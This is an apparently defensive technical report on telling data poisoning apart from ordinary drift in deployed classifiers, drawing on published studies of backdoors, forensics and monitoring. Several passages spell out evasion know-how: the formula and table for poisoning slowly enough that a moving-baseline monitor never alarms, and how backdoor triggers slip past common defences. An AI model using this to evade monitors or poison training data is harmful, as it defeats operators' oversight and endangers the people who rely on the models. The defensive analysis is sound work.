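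2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers.
3. They added the classifier's 14 outputs to those numbers.
4. A statistical test estimated how often two samples would differ this much by chance.

The average AUROC stayed almost level through the first wave of COVID-19. The label-free test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both after a delay. Kore and colleagues concluded that performance alone is a poor indicator of data drift.

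This change was abrupt and innocent, but there was no matching drop in the score, so it doesn't show how often innocent drops are sudden. However, the guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's inputs as a sign of compromise, so under it a hospital monitoring its X-rays in spring 2020 would have had grounds to suspect an attacker.

The steady AUROC is also weaker evidence about individual classes. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues artificially added more patients from one hospital site, and scores averaged over all conditions changed by less than 3%. Scores for single conditions were the most likely to change, but the researchers describe them as "very noisy". The study also took its labels from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that a change in patients can affect such software and hide a real loss of performance.

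The label-free test is also an unreliable guide to how quickly the data is changing. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images in each sample, it never detected an increase in the share of men. So if the mix of patients changes steadily, the date of the alarm depends partly on which group is growing and how many images the hospital collects.

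Outdated sampling can make a gradual change look like a sudden drop in performance. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, in proportion to its patients. Suppose each patient produces one alert, and 8% of alerts are false for men and 20% for women. The monthly check shows 9.2% false alerts. If the patients gradually become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still shows 9.2%. When the hospital updates the sample to match its current patients, the measured rate roughly doubles in one month, although neither the model nor the patient mix changed suddenly.

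### Slow poisoning and the choice of baseline

An attacker who knows the rule can poison a model slowly. A moving baseline makes this easier because it adapts to gradual damage. If a class loses 0.4 points of recall a week, the average of its previous four weeks is only 1 point above the current score. The measured drop therefore never reaches a 2-point limit, even though the class loses 10 points in 25 weeks.

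In general, if recall falls by d points a week and the baseline is the average of the previous w weeks, then

Gap between baseline and current score = d(w + 1) / 2

The fastest steady loss that stays within a limit of L points is therefore 2L/(w + 1) points per week. A longer baseline forces the attacker to go more slowly but also keeps the alarm on longer after a harmless drop. The table uses a 2-point limit and ignores chance variation.

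| Baseline | Fastest weekly loss without an alarm | Weeks to lose 10 points at that rate | Weeks of alarms after a harmless, lasting 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 4 weeks | 0.8 points | 12.5 | 3 |
| Previous 12 weeks | 0.31 points | 32.5 | 8 |
| Previous 26 weeks | 0.15 points | 67.5 | 16 |
| Fixed at release | None | Not possible without an alarm | Until someone resets the baseline |

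A limit this tight needs a lot of labels. With 100 labels per class per week and a four-week baseline, a healthy class would fall more than 2 points below its average by chance in about a quarter of weeks. Reducing that to one week in a thousand takes about 2,200 labels per class per week. An operator with fewer labels has to widen the limit, which lets an attacker poison the data faster without triggering an alarm.

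A fixed baseline catches slow poisoning because the losses add up. In the running example, a class has 92% recall at release, 100 new labels a week and an alarm below 87%. If recall falls by 0.4 points a week, the monitor has a better than even chance of raising an alarm by week 7, when the class has lost less than 3 points. By week 10 the chance is about 83%. A CUSUM that keeps the original miss rate as its reference also accumulates these losses.

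But a monitor with a fixed baseline reacts to every lasting change, regardless of cause. If a harmless shift in the traffic makes a class harder and its recall settles at 87%, the same monitor raises an alarm in 43% of weeks, or about 22 times a year. If the shift affects ten classes this way, the operator gets more than 200 alarms a year. These aren't false alarms in the usual sense, because recall has fallen, but they are misleading as signs of poisoning.

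The usual remedy is to reset the baseline once the operator has found an innocent explanation. But if the operator resets it routinely, the fixed baseline becomes a slow-moving one. Three resets after drops of 5 points each would let a class fall from 92% to 77%. The operator can avoid this by keeping the score from release and setting a second limit, unaffected by resets, on the total drop from that score. It also helps to run a moving baseline alongside the fixed one, since it can detect a new sudden drop in a class that has already declined for innocent reasons.

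### Evidence that slow poisoning works

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated slow poisoning in 2008, long before the guidance appeared. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* examines a detector that looks for unusual traffic on a large computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the main patterns in how measurements of past traffic vary together, then flags traffic that doesn't fit them. The attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is learning, so that a later attack fits the learned patterns.

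The team used measurements from Abilene, a US research network, taken every five minutes on 54 links. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood part of a network with traffic. When the attacker poisoned a single week of data by raising traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, the detector missed 50%.

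The slow version resembles the moving-baseline example. Each week's junk traffic becomes part of the detector's baseline, so a slightly larger amount the next week looks normal too. A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reported that slow poisoning greatly reduced the junk traffic required and only moderately lengthened the attack. An attacker with limited resources may therefore prefer to go slowly even if nobody is monitoring the speed of the decline.

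These experiments targeted an anomaly detector and didn't include a performance monitor. But the detector's recall for the attack class, the share of attacks it catches, fell from 96% to about 50%. An operator who tested each retrained version on a fixed set of simulated attacks would have had a good chance of noticing. The decline took only three weeks, so a monthly check would have recorded it as one sudden drop. Applying the rule would then have correctly identified poisoning, but only because the checks were too infrequent to show that the decline was gradual.

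Accuracy can also look normal until a single late collapse. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed that an image classifier's accuracy could fall from 82% to 28% in one update after a period of hidden poisoning. The rule would correctly suggest an attacker, but the date of the drop would be a poor guide to when the poisoning began. An operator who went back to the version just before the collapse would restore a model that was already poisoned. One proposed defence is to compare the current model's outputs with those of a much older copy. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* that this comparison helped identify the poisoned examples.

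### Drift detectors on poisoned data

If poisoning caused a recognisable kind of change, a drift detector might raise more alarms on poisoned data than on clean data. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested this with IoTID20, a dataset of network traffic from household and other connected devices. They trained five kinds of model that learn continuously from a stream, poisoned the training data, and ran EDDM, which monitors the spacing between errors, on the models' predictions. They also tried DDM and another detector, ADWIN, which raised fewer alarms.

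The table shows results for flipped labels without any defence. Each cell gives the number of EDDM alarms, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No poison | 40% of training examples poisoned | All training examples poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 13 (94.2%) | 13 (94.2%) | 10 (5.8%) |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 13 (94.2%) | 13 (94.2%) | 10 (5.8%) |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 13 (94.2%) | 3 (83.9%) | 10 (5.8%) |
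| Leveraging Bagging | 0 (89.8%) | 15 (19.1%) | 10 (5.8%) |
| Streaming Random Patches | 2 (93.6%) | 5 (28.6%) | 7 (5.5%) |

Three of the five models gave 13 alarms without any poisoning. For those three, reversing every label lowered accuracy from 94% to 6% but reduced the number of alarms. Only the other two gave more alarms under both levels of poisoning than without it.

The three 13s are probably the same result repeated. The published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score of these unpoisoned models are exactly what a model would get by assigning every input to the more common of two classes, if that class made up 94.2% of the data. Such a model misclassifies every member of the rare class and nothing else. The spacing between its errors then depends only on the order of the data, and EDDM raises an alarm when members of the rare class arrive close together. The models with 5.8% accuracy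 fit the opposite case, where every input is assigned to the rare class, and all of them gave ten alarms.

If this explanation is right, three of the unpoisoned models had 94% accuracy and 0% recall for the rare class. Measuring per-class recall would have revealed this failure before any attack. EDDM's alarms instead reflected the order of the traffic.

Poisoning with noise gave no clearer pattern. Nwokoye and colleagues added small random changes to the inputs and left the labels correct. Leveraging Bagging went from no alarms to 24 when they poisoned 40% of the examples, then back to none when they poisoned all of them. Streaming Random Patches gave 13 alarms without poison and none with all examples poisoned. The same kind of model had given only two alarms without poison in the label-flipping experiment, so the count can change a lot between runs even without an attack.

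The researchers also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned examples. None coincided with a flipped label. With noise, at most one alarm per run coincided with an altered example, including one of Leveraging Bagging's 24 alarms. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers don't explain how they matched alarms with examples, and they report no match even when every training label was wrong. They conclude that a detected drift doesn't prove poisoning.

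The experiment used one dataset, and Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so it can't show how often EDDM raises an alarm on poisoned streams in general. But a clean stream produced as many drift alarms as most of the poisoned ones, which is a reason not to count these alarms as evidence of an attack.

Some drift detectors examine individual inputs instead of errors. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied detectors that pick out the most unusual files for human analysts to inspect. To succeed, a malicious file had to fool the malware classifier and look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. They found that poisoning that worked very well against the classifier alone often worked less well against the classifier and detector together.

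More poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the detectors learned to place files with the attacker's hidden trigger further from typical harmless files, so analysts were more likely to see them. This gives attackers a reason to use little poison, which may also do less damage to any measured score. But the result depended on the type of detector, and these detectors do not raise alarms about falling performance. Yang and colleagues show that a drift detector can help against some poisoning, but not that it can tell poisoning from drift. In their setting, the most unusual-looking files also go into the next training set, so a routine response to drift can add poison to that set.

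### How much the speed should change an operator's mind

The value of the rule depends on how common attacks are and on how often each cause produces a sudden drop. Suppose an operator sees 50 drops from other causes for every one caused by poisoning, and ten of those 50 are sudden. Ignoring speed, the chance that a drop comes from poisoning is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The table shows how speed changes that figure.

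| Share of poisoning drops that are sudden | Chance of poisoning after a sudden drop | Chance of poisoning after a gradual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

In the first row, a sudden drop makes poisoning about four times as likely, which is consistent with the rule, but more than nine in ten sudden drops are not caused by poisoning. An operator could reasonably investigate sudden drops first, but shouldn't announce an attack because of one.

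The rule gets weaker as attackers adapt by making drops more gradual. If only 20% of poisoning drops are sudden, the same share as for innocent drops, a drop's speed doesn't help identify its cause. If the share is lower than that, a gradual drop is more suspicious than a sudden one. The guidance is public, so an attacker who has read it can choose how quickly performance drops, and therefore which row of the table applies.

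## Tests that separate a poisoned model from changed data

Most alarms about a class will have an innocent cause, because ordinary change is much more common than poisoning. Suppose an operator monitors 20 classes for 50 months, or 1,000 class-months. Recall drops because of poisoning in one class-month and because of harmful distribution shift in 30, and nothing happens in the other 969. If the monitor catches 90% of real drops and raises a false alarm in 1% of the uneventful class-months, it will raise about 38 alarms on average, of which about one will be due to poisoning.

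| What happened | Class-months | Expected alarms | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 1 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Harmful shift | 30 | 27 | 72% |
| No real drop | 969 | 9.7 | 26% |

The operator gets about 38 alarms, of which about 2% come from poisoning. These rates are illustrative, not measured. If poisoning affected ten class-months instead of one, it would cause about 20% of alarms, so even an operator who expects frequent attacks needs further tests before attributing an alarm to poisoning. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work.

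### Checking whether the model changed

New poisoning cannot explain a fresh drop in performance if the model's weights are unchanged and so are the data sources it uses to make predictions, such as a searchable database or a list of malicious websites. To check the weights, the operator can compute their cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compare it with the hash recorded at release.

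The operator can also rerun the model on the trusted set. An unchanged model should reproduce its old score almost exactly, so a different result suggests a software fault or altered test examples.

When an unchanged model's score falls, usually either the traffic has changed or a pipeline fault is corrupting the inputs. Earlier poisoning is still a possible cause, since a backdoor already in the model can lower recall on live traffic when someone starts using the trigger. False user feedback can also make a healthy model look worse.

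### Comparing two models on two datasets

If the model did change, the operator can run the old and new versions on both the trusted set and a fresh sample of traffic with expert labels. The table shows recall for one class in four possible cases.

| Old model, trusted set | Old model, fresh traffic | New model, trusted set | New model, fresh traffic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 91% | 74% | 73% | The update damaged the model |
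| 92% | 73% | 92% | 73% | The data changed |
| 92% | 73% | 74% | 90% | The new model adapted to changed data and got worse on old examples |
| 92% | 91% | 92% | 73% | The update did damage on inputs that the trusted set lacks |

In the first case, the old model still scores 91% on current traffic, so a change in traffic cannot have caused the drop. In the second, both versions of the model do well on the old examples and badly on the new ones, so the update did not cause the drop.

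Testing both versions on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. With 100 fresh members of the class, scores of 91% and 73% could mean that the old model alone classified 20 correctly and the new model alone classified 2 correctly. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to the old model would occur by chance about 6 times in 100,000.

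The comparison can show that an update made the model worse, but not that an attacker was responsible, because harmless retraining on shifted data can also lower the score on a trusted set. For example, in *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that outlines brain tumours in scans and tested each version on the same 200 patients, all scanned after treatment. They scored each version by how well its outlines overlapped an expert's, with 1 as a perfect match.

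The best version scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. As the researchers added more scans taken before surgery, the score fell to 0.698 over the next five versions, even though the scans were genuine. Meanwhile, scores on the incoming scans rose from 0.892 to as high as 0.931, though each score came from a different batch of patients. An operator who looked only at the fixed test set could have mistaken this adaptation for an attack.

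The comparison still narrows the search more than the speed of the drop does. If, in the illustrative figures, it ruled out all the false alarms and attributed every poisoning and a fifth of the harmful shifts to the update, about six of the 38 alarms would remain. The share caused by poisoning would rise from 2% to 14%.

### Relabelling a sample and removing a source

If an update looks suspicious, the operator can have independent experts relabel a random sample of the training data added since the previous version, without seeing the existing labels. The experts should also relabel a sample of older data for comparison, because honest labels contain mistakes too.

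Suppose the experts find that 24 of 300 new examples labelled B belong to A, compared with 6 of 300 older ones. This difference is too large to attribute to chance. An attacker may have flipped labels, but a new contractor could also have misunderstood the difference between A and B. Records of who supplied each label, and when, may help distinguish between these explanations.

Random samples often miss rare poison. In the hypothetical hospital attack described earlier, an insider added 250 images to a million. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 78% of the time. The operator can improve the odds by choosing training examples that resemble the newly misclassified inputs. Relabelling also fails when the attacker alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct.

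Another test is to retrain the model without a suspect data source and see whether recall recovers. For comparison, the operator should train a second model that keeps the suspect source but drops the same amount of data at random from other sources, since a smaller training set can itself change the score. When results vary widely between training runs, the operator needs to train each version several times. If recall normally varies by 2 points between runs, a recovery from 74% to 91% is convincing, but one from 74% to 78% in a single run is not.

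With 16 possible sources, testing each one separately takes 16 retrainings. If only one is responsible, the operator can find it in about four by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. Halving can fail when an attacker has spread poison across several sources, because the poison left in the training data may still be enough to do damage.

Removing an honest source can restore the score too. In the tumour experiment, the version trained without any pre-surgery scans scored 0.726 on the fixed patients, while the version trained with all of them scored 0.698. Retraining without those scans would therefore have wrongly suggested that they were faulty.

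### Tracing errors to training examples

Poison forensics starts from a known error and searches for the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that needs the misclassified input, the model and all of its training data. It works in five steps:

1. It estimates how each training example affected the weights in the model's final layer.
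2. It divides the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It further trains a copy of the model to forget one cluster while retaining the rest.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, the method treats the cluster as innocent and discards it.
5. It divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can discard no more. Those left are the suspected poison.

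One experiment put a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the model's loss for the attacker's chosen class, where a lower loss means more confidence. The loss averaged 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Making the model forget a clean cluster of training data lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), because poison then made up more of the remaining data. Making it forget the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

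This also indirectly supports retraining without a suspect source, since a harmful group of examples had the opposite effect from an innocent group. But the researchers approximated removal by further training, and they measured confidence in one wrong answer instead of recall for a class.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Average run times ranged from 2 to 209 minutes on a computer with one graphics processor. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, which had roughly 5,000 poisoned examples, the reported rates imply that the method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean examples.

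The method did much better than four existing poison detectors that the researchers adapted for the task. On a malware backdoor, only 2.1% of the examples flagged by one adapted detector were poisoned, and another found no trigger. The new method also withstood attempts to mislead it. In one face recognition test, 10,000 decoy examples lowered its precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but they also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

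These results do not show that the method can explain a drop across a whole class. The experiments covered backdoors and attacks on single inputs, and each search began with an error the researchers knew came from poisoning. They note that low model accuracy can also cause errors and leave a full study of those errors to others. An operator could trace many of a class's new errors separately and check whether they lead to the same training examples, but the researchers did not test this.

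Honest data can also look responsible for an error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies errors in which a model gives an answer chosen by the attacker. A participant with many honest examples of that class also pushes the model towards that answer, so measuring only influence on the error can lead to a false accusation.

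They solve this by measuring each participant's influence twice, once on the misclassified input and once on a random input paired with the same answer. Honest participants with many examples of the class strongly influence both results, while attackers mainly influence the result for the misclassified input. Jia and colleagues found that the earlier method by Shan and colleagues worked less well when the training data was unbalanced. This is a concern when monitoring rare classes, where a few suppliers may provide most of the examples.

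### Replaying known changes on old data

If comparing the models suggests that the data changed, the operator still needs to know what changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in how the pipeline records it. Its example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces activity counts with zero.

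The method reproduces the observed changes on old data with known labels:

1. It applies each known fault to the old records. If a field is now missing from 25% of records, for example, it removes that field from the same share of old ones and fills the gaps as the live pipeline would.
2. It gives more weight to old records that resemble the current population, using only fields that the faults did not affect.
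3. It runs the model on the altered records and scores its predictions against the known labels.
4. It repeats the test with one fault repaired. The difference estimates how much that repair would help.

Leest and colleagues added artificial faults to real datasets that already contained population differences. In a group of 12 datasets where the fault was missing data, assuming that performance had not changed gave an average error of 4.81 points in the estimated F1 score. Reproducing only the population change reduced the error to 3.80 points, reproducing only the fault reduced it to 3.95, and reproducing both reduced it to 2.63. Reproducing both was not always the most accurate method, since assuming no change gave a smaller error for F1 scores on loan defaults with missing data.

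An operator who suspects poisoning can use the method to test an innocent explanation. If recall has fallen by 19 points and replaying a known fault produces a fall of 18, the fault can explain nearly all of the decline. If the replay produces a fall of only 3 points, the investigation should continue, but the unexplained 16 points are not proof of poisoning. In the music-service example, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8 that occurred even without the artificial faults, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled from the week before.

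The main experiments also assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. The method does not cover faults in labels, so it cannot reproduce label flipping. Leest and colleagues did not test any form of poisoning.

### AEGIS and its decision rules

AEGIS, the system behind the tumour experiment, uses test results to make decisions about medical models that keep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers make some model changes without a new application if the changes were agreed in advance. According to Afdideh and colleagues, regulators do not specify which scores should block an update or trigger a return to an earlier version.

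AEGIS makes one of four decisions about each new model and can separately raise an alarm about the model already in use. The table shows the main rules for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sensitivity is recall for patients with sepsis, and specificity is recall for patients without it. The drift score is the share of 34 input features whose distribution has changed significantly.

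| Output | Main condition |
|---|---|
| REJECT | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| CLINICAL REVIEW | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first approved model's 0.723, or specificity is below 0.60 |
| CONDITIONAL APPROVAL | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| APPROVE | None of the conditions above applies |
| ALARM | On new data, the released model's sensitivity is below 0.65 or has fallen by more than a set tolerance, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

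Afdideh and colleagues call all these thresholds illustrative and say a real product would need a formal risk analysis. Some thresholds are too small for the available data to test reliably. The fixed test set has 4,067 patients, but if sepsis is as common there as in the initial training data, only about 360 had it. The standard error of sensitivity would then be about 2.4 percentage points, more than the permitted drop of 1.5 points. Testing every model on the same patients removes some of this noise. Even so, when the researchers resampled the test data for the one update sent to CLINICAL REVIEW, they got the same decision only 59% of the time.

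That update followed the addition of genuine data from a second hospital. In a later test that was closer to poisoning, the researchers flipped 80% of positive labels and 30% of negative ones in a batch of 25,000 records and added heavy noise to the features. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the released one. This shows that the rules respond to massive corruption, but a real attacker would probably avoid such an obvious change.

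After the researchers added 100 extremely distorted records, the new model's sensitivity was 0.697, which is 0.026 below the reference. Under the rule in the table, this result requires CLINICAL REVIEW, but AEGIS approved the model and raised an alarm. The researchers attribute the approval to an exception that apparently suspends the comparison with the reference when an alarm is active. Such an exception could relax a check when the incoming data looks most suspicious.

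Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS handles only natural drift, and that an attacker could harm particular patient groups without lowering overall scores. They propose running earlier approved versions in "shadow" mode, where nobody acts on their predictions. A sudden rise in disagreement with the current model, especially for one group of patients, would prompt an investigation.

Abtahi and colleagues proposed a similar check earlier in 2026. They would compare the current model with its two previous versions and ask radiologists to review the cases where the versions disagree. Neither team has tested its proposal against poisoning.

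Shadow versions run on live traffic, so they can reveal a backdoor even when no example in the fixed test set contains its trigger. If only the current model has the backdoor, its predictions will differ from those of the older versions on inputs with the trigger. But a difference does not show which prediction is right, and useful updates also cause differences. If the older versions contain the same backdoor, all the versions may give the same wrong answer.

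### Why the data may not reveal an attack

Even with all the training data, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an attacker planted a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal proof.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to label them as cats. A model could learn the same association from an unpoisoned collection with many cats in hats.

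Some triggers work even on models that no one has poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet data classify the picture as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in other models trained on clean data, including some that let a small patch change the model's prediction.

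Every backdoor defence therefore relies on an assumption that can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others look for a small trigger and can miss one as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean inputs, which is not always true when the examples are correctly labelled. Defences that guarantee protection against a limited number of altered examples assume that the model can do well using only common features, although rare ones often matter.

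Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains k such examples. The output can measure how strongly the model favours the example's label. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it changes the output a lot. The method flags the training examples that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, the method may flag the examples with that feature instead, but the natural feature would work better as a trigger than the attacker's.

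This limit applies to backdoors, and some attacks can still be detected. Experts can tell that a picture of a cat labelled "dog" is mislabelled because they know the correct label. When the labels are plausible, evidence from outside the dataset matters more, such as access logs or a group of new accounts that submitted similar examples.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

An investigation can take days or weeks, and the model may keep making mistakes in the meantime. The operator can go back to an earlier version, pause retraining or send the affected class to human reviewers. Leest and colleagues also mention warning people who use the model's predictions.

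Rolling back to the earlier version is the obvious choice when the two-model comparison points to the update as the cause. In the first case in the comparison table, rolling back raises recall on current traffic from 73% to 91%, whether the damage came from an attacker or from faulty retraining. If both versions score 73%, rolling back does not help this class and loses any improvements the update made elsewhere. If the new model had adapted to changed data, as in the third case, rolling back would lower recall from 90% to 73%, or 170 more misses per 1,000 members of the class. The earlier version may contain the same poison, so the operator should check it before redeploying it.

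Pausing retraining prevents more poison from reaching the model, but it also prevents the model from adapting to drift. Suppose drift lowers a class's recall by 1 percentage point each week and weekly retraining would have prevented the loss. With 1,000 members of the class a week, a four-week pause causes 10, 20, 30 and then 40 extra misses, or 100 in total.

In the tumour experiment, such a pause lasted through five consecutive updates. AEGIS rejected them all because it allowed no decline from the last released version, even though the new scans had not been poisoned. The researchers found that with a tolerance of 0.019, AEGIS would have accepted all five. But each approval would have lowered the standard for the next update, which is how gradual poisoning can get past a moving baseline.

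During a pause, the operator can keep collecting and labelling data but store it separately until someone has checked it. In the sepsis test, AEGIS instead added every batch to the training pool, even if it rejected the resulting model, so later versions would have trained on the corrupted records too.

Human review helps whether poisoning or drift caused the errors, as long as reviewers check the class to which the model wrongly assigned the inputs. In the earlier example of flipped labels, the poisoned model assigned 340 of 1,000 members of class A to class B. Reviewing all 1,300 inputs assigned to B would find all 340 and take about 43 hours at two minutes per input. If drift caused the errors, the corrected labels can be used to retrain the model.

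That much review is impractical if B is the class of harmless files and contains millions of them. In that case, the operator can review only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. This would find most of the 300 errors that the poisoned update added, with less than a quarter of the review work. If the data changed instead, both models are likely to make the same mistakes, so reviewers would see few of them.
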